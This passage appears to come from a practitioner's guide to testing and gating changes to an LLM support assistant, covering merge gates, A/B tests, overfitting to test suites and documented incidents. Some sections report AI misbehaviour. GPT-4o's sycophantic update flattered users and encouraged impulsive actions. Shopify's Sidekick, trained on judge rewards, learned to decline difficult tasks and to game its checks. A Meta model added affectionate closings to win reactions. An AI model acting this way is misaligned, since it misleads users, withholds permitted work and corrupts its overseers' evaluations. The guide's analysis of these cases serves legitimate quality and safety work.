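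Predicting individual flips would allow an even smaller test, but Sheng and Lu found no signal that worked across tasks and updates. On multiple-choice questions, the new model's confidence was the best predictor. Among questions the old model had answered correctly on one large benchmark, it separated flips from other answers with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.85 (guessing gives 0.5). With the questions the old model had got wrong included, the AUROC fell to 0.59 to 0.63.

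On programming and harder mathematics, measuring how much the update had changed the probability of the answer's words helped more often. Combining several signals rarely improved on the best single signal. The study used only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and its methods need internal data that providers of closed models do not fully expose.

Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. This gave a clear net gain in one of three examples, where the score on 164 programming problems rose by 1.8 points, or about three problems. In the other two, the old model fixed some failures but got a similar number of requests wrong that the new model had answered correctly. They also chose the signals after seeing the results. A gate therefore can't safely skip a case just because a model predicts that its result won't change.

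### Gates tested on faulty prompts and real releases

The most direct way to test a gate is to give it changes known to be bad. Maiorano (2026) did this in *LLM Readiness Harness* with a GPT-4.1 system that sends support tickets to the right department. One faulty prompt biased the choice of department, and another removed important safety rules. Maiorano ran each prompt on 60 customer-support tickets and 60 IT tickets. The table gives the change from the baseline in percentage points.

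| Tickets | Fault | Correct department | Whole task successful | Policy followed | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support | Biased choice | +7 | +3 | −8 | Blocked |
| Customer support | Safety rules removed | +7 | −27 | −97 | Blocked |
| IT | Biased choice | −1 | −3 | −2 | Blocked |
| IT | Safety rules removed | +2 | −33 | −93 | Blocked |

The gate blocked all four. On customer-support tickets, the biased prompt improved both the choice of department and overall success, so a gate that checked only those two measures would have approved it.

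However, Maiorano reports no results for harmless changes, so the rate of false alarms is unknown and may be high. On the IT tickets, the biased prompt lowered policy compliance by about two points, or only one or two tickets out of 60. A gate that blocks changes over such small differences would probably block many harmless edits too.

In the same study, an ordinary prompt revision had the side effect of lowering policy compliance. The new prompt replaced the department definitions with guidance on decisions, including policy reminders, and required a stricter output format. On three samples of 200 tickets from each collection, the slowest replies arrived about 10% sooner, and the choice of department was about as accurate as before. But policy compliance fell from 97% to 89% on customer-support tickets and from 96% to 87.5% on IT tickets. Both drops are at least as large as the eight-point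 drop that accompanied a block in the fault test.

*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) followed real releases of a marketing assistant for four weeks. The gate ran 38 times over more than 20 internal releases, while the test set grew from 59 to 133 scenarios. The gate ran after each merge, so it could block a release but not the merge itself.

To pass, a release needed a task success rate of at least 80%, a safety pass rate of at least 95%, and sources in at least 80% of the answers that required them. It also had to keep track of earlier messages in at least 90% of the relevant tests and deliver 95% of its responses within 15 seconds. A narrow miss put the release on hold for a person to review. The gate rejected a release outright if any measure fell below 70% of its target.

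The gate rejected two early versions because they cited too few sources, and would have approved both if it had not measured citations. The study gives less evidence about smaller faults. Task success was normally 92 to 95%, but a fall from 93% to 81% would still have met the target. A version that failed 30% of its safety tests would have gone to a person for review rather than being rejected automatically.

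Maiorano also compared the gate with an LLM judge on 60 cases and found little agreement, with a kappa of 0.13. The paper attributes the disagreements to slow responses and routing errors, which don't show in the text of a reply. The judge, in turn, found some poor content that the gate's checks had missed.

The shop can test its gate with both harmful and harmless changes. For harmful ones, Bhardwaj suggests faults such as deleting an instruction, removing a tool or cutting off part of the context. Replacing a word with a synonym should usually make no difference, so blocking that change would suggest a false alarm. If the gate catches 20 harmful changes out of 20, it could still miss up to about 15% of similar faults by the 3/n rule.

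### When to block, warn or allow an override

The response should depend on both the possible harm and the strength of the evidence.

| Result at the shop | Response |
|---|---|
| A refund goes to an unverified customer, or a reply reveals another customer's data | Block after one confirmed failure |
| The total or the account-takeover pass rate shows a clear drop | Block |
| The data cannot rule out an unacceptable loss | Run more cases, then ask a person to decide |
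| Responses exceed the limit on time or cost | Block |
| Tone scores fall, or a smaller intent looks worse | Warn, and show the transcripts |
| The judge or the test database is unavailable | Report no result, and do not count it as a pass |

Sometimes merging a flawed change is the safer choice. Suppose the live assistant has started to refund some orders twice. A developer has a fix, but it makes replies to order-status questions worse. Blocking the fix would protect the test score, but the shop would keep losing money. The head of support should be able to override the gate by giving a written reason and a deadline for repairing the order-status replies. The developer who wrote the change shouldn't be able to override the gate alone.

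The shop should later check what happened after each override. If most of the changes merged this way caused no trouble, the gate is probably too strict. If several caused the failures the gate had predicted, people are overriding it too readily.

Some changes, such as a shorter refund window, are supposed to make old cases fail. The developer can update those cases in the same pull request, but the person responsible for refund policy should approve the new answers. Otherwise, a developer could get any change through the gate by rewriting the cases it fails.

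### Changes that nobody merged

A merge gate runs only when someone changes the shop's code. The assistant also depends on the courier's tracking service, help pages that staff can edit and a model that another company operates. A change to any of these can alter the assistant's behaviour without a pull request.

A newer model can do worse with a prompt written for an older one. In Maiorano's tests on financial questions, GPT-4.1 scored 0.67 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.39 with the same prompt on a measure of how well the retrieved text supported the answers. The 95th-percentile response time rose from 3.6 to 9.0 seconds. On scientific claims, the two models' overall scores were the same. Maiorano suggests that GPT-5.2 may paraphrase more freely, which the measure penalizes, or that the prompt didn't suit it. No human checked the answers, so the real loss in quality could be smaller. Maiorano switched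 models deliberately, but a provider that updated the model behind an existing name could cause a similar drop without warning.

The shop should request an exact model version where the provider offers one, and run the suite every night even if nobody has merged anything. It can compare each night's results with an average over several earlier weeks, because using a single lucky run as the baseline would make later nights look worse. At the 5% level, nightly tests would produce about 18 false alarms a year. Many of these could be avoided by repeating the test with new trials before alerting anyone.

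When the score really has dropped, the team can first regrade some stored replies to see whether the judge has changed. If their scores haven't changed, the team can check the tools and help pages, then run the same prompt on an earlier model version.

Nightly tests can still miss a problem that begins in the morning or affects only new kinds of question. Scoring live traffic continuously, as Dropbox does, can detect some of these problems within hours. If the provider's model has changed, restoring the previous version of the shop's code won't help. The shop needs an alternative it has already tested, such as an earlier model version or a model from another provider. Providers eventually retire old versions, so the shop should test the replacement before then, as it would any other candidate.

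## Whether a passed gate predicts quality in use

A merge gate helps customers only if versions that score better in the suite also serve them better. This property is called predictive validity, and a suite can lack it even when its grader is accurate. Suppose a candidate version names the relevant refund rule more often, and both the grader and the staff prefer its replies. If customers ignore the sentence naming the rule, they will contact the shop again as often as before.

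To release a prompt edit on its score alone, a team needs to know whether changes in the score have predicted changes in users' results, which only past changes can show. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) points out that teams usually check other things, such as whether a judge agrees with people on single replies or whether a benchmark ranks different models as people do.

### Comparing score changes with live results

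For each release, the team records the change in the suite score and then runs an A/B test that randomly assigns customers to the old or new version. The shop could measure the share of conversations that end without a hand-over or a repeat contact within seven days. After many releases, it can calculate how strongly changes in the score correlate with changes in this share.

Chance errors make the correlation look weaker than it is. Schultzberg shows that the observed squared correlation is about

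κ_S × κ_Y × R²

Here R² is the squared correlation between the true changes. κ_S is the share of the variation in measured suite changes that reflects real differences, and κ_Y is the same share for the live results. In Schultzberg's example of a support assistant, R² is 0.6, κ_S is 0.8 and κ_Y is 0.5, so the team would observe an R² of only 0.24. In simulations with 200 past changes, subtracting the known sampling error from the measured variation removes most of this bias, but few teams have run that many A/B tests.

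Even with an R² of 0.6, the team would need live tests for most changes. Suppose it accepts a 10% risk that a released change brings no benefit, and the suite measures score changes with a standard error of 1 point. The team could release a change without a live test only if the score rose by at least 2.94 points, and reject one only if the score fell by at least 3.02. About 80% of changes would fall between these thresholds. With a standard error of 2 points, close to the 2.2 points in the shop's paired comparison of 150 cases, the release threshold rises to 5.18. These figures assume normally distributed effects and a known correlation.

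Published results are mixed. At Nubank, Gupta and colleagues compared 11 versions of an assistant that answers questions about card delivery. Versions with lower failure rates in the suite also got better ratings from customers. The two versions that improved most in the suite, by 20 to 25 points, raised the bank's customer-satisfaction score by 37 points over the first version. A version that barely improved in the suite brought almost no gain in customer satisfaction.

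However, the first version could only search help articles and transfer customers to staff, whereas later ones could track and reissue cards. A suite that distinguishes such different versions may not distinguish two wordings of the same prompt. Pooling different kinds of change can also create a misleading correlation. Schultzberg constructs an example in which the suite predicts nothing within either of two kinds of change, yet the squared correlation across both is 0.81.

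*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (Gong, Liggett and colleagues, 2026) examined smaller differences and found a much weaker link between benchmark scores and results in use. It compared five offline benchmarks with 20 live experiments on a tool that suggests edits as programmers type. None of the correlations it shows was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. On one benchmark, higher scores accompanied slightly more accepted suggestions but also many more dismissed ones, perhaps because the score rose when the model made more suggestions of any kind.

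The study ran too few experiments to show that the benchmarks are useless. It analysed two phases of development separately, with at most ten experiments in each, and a rank correlation from ten experiments has to exceed about 0.65 in magnitude to be significant, even before correction for multiple comparisons. On one benchmark, a higher ratio of accepted to rejected suggestions went with fewer dismissals in live use in both phases (rank correlations of −0.71 and −0.45).

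Live results also depend on parts of the product that a suite may not run. Hiding suggestions that a programmer had already ignored cut dismissals by 22%, with no change to the model. OpenAI's researchers checked their forecasts of misbehaviour against live rates, but they were forecasting something narrower, because the same graders scored both the simulated and the real replies.

### What blocked changes leave out

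A blocked change never reaches customers, so nobody learns whether blocking it was right. Suppose the shop's gate blocks 40 of 200 changes in a year. The shop can learn from live results how many of the other 160 did harm, but not how many of the 40 would have helped. Nubank's evidence has this gap because Gupta and colleagues used the suite to drop weak versions before any customer saw them.

The missing results can distort the correlation in either direction. Passed changes tend to have similar scores, which usually makes the correlation look weaker. But in one of Schultzberg's examples, correcting a log that lacks these results for noise makes a true R² of 0.6 look like 1, because the correction subtracts more variation than the log contains.

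The gap widens if a team also stops A/B testing changes with high scores. Schultzberg simulated a product for which large gains in suite scores stopped helping users partway through the simulation. The share of released changes that brought no benefit rose to 31%, although the gate was meant to keep it below 10%. When the team monitored only the changes it still A/B tested, it detected the problem in 1.7% of runs. When it also A/B tested a random 40% of the changes it would otherwise have released untested, it detected the problem in 96%.

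The shop can test a random share of its passed changes in the same way, and some of its blocked ones. It should try blocked changes only where a mistake does little harm, such as in replies about order status. If the gate blocked a change for refunding unverified customers, the shop should not try that change on real customers.

### Three changes to Claude Code

In April 2026, Anthropic traced weeks of complaints about its programming assistant, Claude Code, to three changes. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes what the company's checks had shown for each change.

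| Change | In effect | Checks before release | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, went from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks | Users found the assistant less intelligent |
| The software deleted old reasoning when a user resumed a session after more than an hour | March 26 to April 10 | Code reviews, automated tests and use by staff found no fault | A bug deleted reasoning on every later turn too |
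| A new instruction limited the length of replies | April 16 to April 20 | Several weeks of testing showed no regression | A broader evaluation later showed a 3% drop |

The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March. At first it could not easily distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback, and neither its tests nor its staff's own use reproduced the problems.

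Tests of the change in reasoning effort had correctly shown a small loss of quality and a large gain in speed, but Anthropic wrongly expected users to accept that trade-off. More test cases wouldn't have revealed the mistake, because a pass rate doesn't measure how much quality people will give up for a shorter wait. An A/B test of the two settings might have revealed it.

The bug in resumed sessions was harder to find. The model kept working but gradually lost the record of why it had chosen its earlier steps, so it became forgetful and repeated itself. Finding the cause took more than a week, and two unrelated internal experiments helped to hide it. A test that runs without a pause can't trigger this bug, however many cases the suite contains. The shop's suite would miss this kind of bug too if its simulated customers always answered within seconds. In some of its cases, the customer should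 leave to look for an order number and come back the next day.

The length limit exposed a gap in the evaluations' coverage. The prompt limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final response, unless the task needed more detail. After the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt and used a wider set of evaluations to measure the effect of each. One of these evaluations showed the 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic didn't report a margin of error or how many evaluations showed no drop, so chance may have played a part, though the same result in two models makes that less likely. The shop's suite could miss a drop of this size even with the right cases, since 150 cases reveal a 5-point drop only about half the time.

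Traces can show changes that pass rates miss. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes Stella Laurenzo's independent audit of 6,852 session files. She found that Claude had shifted from researching the code first to editing it straight away. A team could track such a habit in its suite even without a rule for when it counts as a failure.

Anthropic plans to run a broad suite on each model for every change to the system prompt and to keep measuring the effect of individual lines. More of its staff will use the public version of Claude Code instead of test builds, which could help expose faults like the one in resumed sessions. Changes that might reduce intelligence will get a waiting period, broader tests and a gradual rollout. Anthropic is also improving its automated code review. In a later check, Opus 4.7 found the session bug when given all the relevant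 code, while Opus 4.6 did not.

### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

A bad change can also pass live experiments. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a widely used ChatGPT model, too eager to please. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that offline test results generally looked good, including those for behaviour. However, none of the tests used for release decisions measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's own rules for its models discouraged it. Users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers who tried it by hand thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but their concerns were more about tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy.

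OpenAI therefore had to weigh good numbers against vague doubts. It launched the update because the signals from users were positive, and later called this the wrong decision. The rollout finished on April 25. By April 27, early use had made the problem clear, and OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage. The next day, it began a rollback to the previous model that took about 24 hours.

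The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this fault. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between paired answers, and usage, but people may enjoy flattery when they first read it. The update's training had also used thumbs ratings as a new reward signal, so the test partly measured what the training had tried to increase. OpenAI said in an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

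Commenting on OpenAI's account, Willison (2025) argues that the biggest mistake was to let automated and A/B test results override the experts' judgment. OpenAI drew a similar lesson and decided to add tests for sycophancy and to allow qualitative evidence of behaviour problems to block a launch, even when the A/B results look good. But the testers' warning is easier to recognize in hindsight, and OpenAI doesn't report how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. Stopping a release for every doubt would delay many harmless changes.

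A team can often test a doubt about a candidate before deciding on it. If one of the shop's staff finds a candidate too agreeable, a developer can write 20 conversations in which a customer wrongly insists that the policy allows a refund after 45 days. The results would show whether the candidate gives in more often than the baseline.

### Raising the score without improving the assistant

A suite becomes less informative when developers keep editing a prompt until its score rises. This is overfitting, and it can happen even if nobody tries to cheat. Suppose 120 of the shop's 150 cases always pass and the other 30 each pass 80% of the time, so the assistant averages 144 passes. A developer tries 20 edits that make no real difference and keeps the one with the highest score. That version will pass about 148 cases on average. The apparent gain of almost 3 percentage points will disappear in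 the next run.

Some edits also produce real gains, but only on the test cases. If a developer adds a sentence about cracked kettles to fix the kettle case, the assistant may still mishandle a cracked lamp.

The standard protection is a held-out set of cases that developers do not use to write or choose edits. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) used 24 tasks to choose among automatically generated prompts for a research assistant. On 500 tasks about other topics, the chosen prompt raised the average score from 0.702 to 0.781. This improvement was smaller than on the 24 tasks, which the paper attributes to choosing from a small sample with a noisy judge. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts tied at 16 correct answers out of 24 during development, then differed by 8.3 points on 120 held-out examples.

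A large search can also produce a prompt that does worse on new tasks. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) found that after GEPA, an automatic prompt optimizer, had improved the score on some tasks, transfer to new tasks was weak or negative.

The shop could set aside 100 of its 400 cases and run them only before major releases. Developers should see the overall result but not the transcripts, because studying the failures would turn the held-out cases into development cases. Choosing among many candidates by their held-out scores also overfits to those cases, though more slowly. Each quarter, the team can replace the held-out cases with fresh conversations from the logs and move the old ones into the development set.

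Training a model on a score creates much stronger pressure to raise it. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a model to predict how often users of Meta's chatbot would react to a reply with a heart. Over ten versions not trained directly for this score, its predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with live changes in the reaction rate. When the researchers used the score as a training reward, the version with the largest weight on it received 28% more hearts in a live test, but its offline helpfulness score fell. Too much weight on the score could also lead a model to add closings such as "Bye! Sending Love!" A score that predicts reactions well for ordinary versions may therefore not do so for versions trained to raise it.

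Shopify saw related behaviour when it used LLM judges and syntax checks as rewards to train Sidekick. The model learned to explain why it couldn't help instead of attempting difficult tasks. It also invented identifiers, used invalid values, and relied on customer tags, which are free-form labels, instead of specific data fields. For example, when a merchant asked for customers whose status was enabled, the model searched for a tag containing "enabled" instead of checking the account-status field.

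Shopify updated its checks and judges to recognize these tricks. Syntax-checking accuracy rose from about 93% to 99%, and the judges' average correlation with human judgments rose from 0.66 to 0.75. The quality of full conversations then recovered, but only to the level of a model trained on example answers, which is a simpler method.

This happened during training, where a model makes many attempts and the reward shapes each update. A developer at the shop makes far fewer attempts but can exploit the same weaknesses by accident. For example, if unclear cases count as neither passes nor failures, a prompt that makes the assistant vaguer could raise the pass rate. The shop should track how many cases go ungraded for each version.

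### Keeping the suite current

A suite needs regular maintenance because the product, its policies and its users change. After an incident, a developer should add a case that fails on the faulty version and passes on the repaired one. Anthropic recommends adding cases for reported failures in order of their effect on users.

The Copilot team built new benchmarks after its live experiments and hands-on tests exposed faults. One has only 19 cases, aimed mostly at known kinds of failure. Gong, Liggett and colleagues found it useful for screening out bad candidates, but its scores barely correlated with how much suggested code programmers kept. A test set built from past incidents can show that known faults have not returned, but it may not predict how satisfied users will be.

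When a policy changes, the shop should correct a case if customers can still make the same request, and retire it if they can't. If the shop stops selling gift cards and the last ones expire, for example, it can retire the cases about them. It should keep a record of each retired case, with the date and reason, so that people can interpret old scores.

A capability test that every version passes can still detect regressions but can't show improvement. Anthropic describes how Qodo, which makes code-review software, was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5. Qodo's tests used single-step coding tasks, which missed the model's gains on longer work. The company then built new tests.

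Jain reports in *How we compare model quality in Cursor* that the maker of the Cursor code editor refreshes its suite every few months using its engineers' own requests. The typical size of the coding tasks roughly doubled between the first and third versions. Cursor has since published version 4.0, on which the top model scored 57.8%. Scores on this version aren't comparable with scores on earlier ones, so every score needs a suite version that identifies the cases, rubrics, judge and simulated customer used to produce it.

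Somebody also has to be responsible for this work. Anthropic tried several arrangements and found that a dedicated team should maintain the shared software, while product teams and experts contribute most of the cases and run the tests. At the shop, an engineer could maintain the software that runs the suite, and the person responsible for refunds could maintain the refund cases, since that person will know about a policy change before the tests start failing.

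### What live testing adds

Each way of testing with real customers can reveal different problems that the gate misses.

| Method | What it can catch | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual rollout | Crashes, slow responses and faults that occur only with real systems and data | Few customers see the change at first, so rare faults may not appear |
| A/B test | Effects on customers' behaviour, such as repeat contacts and abandoned chats | It needs many customers and a suitable measure of success |
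| Live scoring | New kinds of question, and declines caused by changes outside the shop's code | It shares the grader's blind spots |

A gradual rollout gives a small share of customers the new version first, so the team can withdraw it before it affects most customers. Gupta and colleagues start with 1 to 5% of traffic and watch satisfaction, errors and transfers to staff. If the shop starts with 1%, the new version handles about 230 conversations in a week. In that week, a fault affecting 1% of conversations has a 90% chance of appearing at least once, but one affecting 0.1% has only about a 20% chance. The team may also need to read the transcripts, since a wrong answer may not trigger an error message.

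An A/B test separates the effect of a change from other causes, such as a rush of late parcels in December. Jain reports that live experiments at Cursor reveal problems its offline suite misses, such as output that a grader accepts but programmers find worse to work with. But A/B tests take too long for the shop to run one for every prompt edit. Suppose 80% of its conversations end without a hand-over or repeat contact. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 79%, it would need about 25,600 conversations with each version, or half a month's traffic. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nubank screens candidates with simulations and uses A/B tests to settle small or ambiguous differences.

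Live scoring continues after every customer has the new version. Jujara, in *Building a Rigorous Conversation Quality Evaluation System for Superhuman Go*, describes a judge that grades about 500 anonymized conversations with a writing assistant each day. It rates each conversation's usefulness from −1 (misled or frustrated the user) to 3 (exceptional), and people periodically check its ratings. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) suggests running the same checks offline and in production, so that a gap between the results can prompt an investigation. But a judge that can't recognize flattery in the suite will also miss it in live traffic.

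Customer reports are still necessary. Anthropic says it could find and fix the Claude Code problems because people sent feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples.

### How much suite a small team needs

Some small teams may do better to spend their time on real users than on building a suite. Anthropic says that new teams can get surprisingly far with manual testing, intuition and daily use of their own product, and that Claude Code began this way. A team with only 2,000 conversations a month could give a new version to 10% of its customers for a month and read all 200 conversations in less than seven hours. The staff would see problems that nobody had thought to put in a suite, and they wouldn't have to wonder whether a suite's score predicted quality in use.

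Anthropic replies that this approach breaks down as a product grows. Users report that the assistant feels worse, but the team can't tell whether a change caused the problem, and it can't check a fix against hundreds of situations before releasing it. Reading every conversation also becomes impractical, and customers in the first 10% encounter faults that a test could have caught.

Small companies also can't easily rely on A/B tests. After a month, with 1,000 conversations per version, the smaller shop would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of about 5 points. To detect a fall of 1 point, it would need to run the test for more than two years. Its 10% rollout would include only about ten account-takeover reports, too few to show that the assistant handles them safely.

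The smaller shop can still start with the 20 to 50 cases that Anthropic suggests, and doesn't need 400 cases and a calibrated judge. Its cases can include the checks its staff already make by hand before each release. Code can check that no refund goes to an unverified customer, and staff can judge tone by reading live conversations. The shop should add an LLM judge when reading takes more time than the staff can spare.
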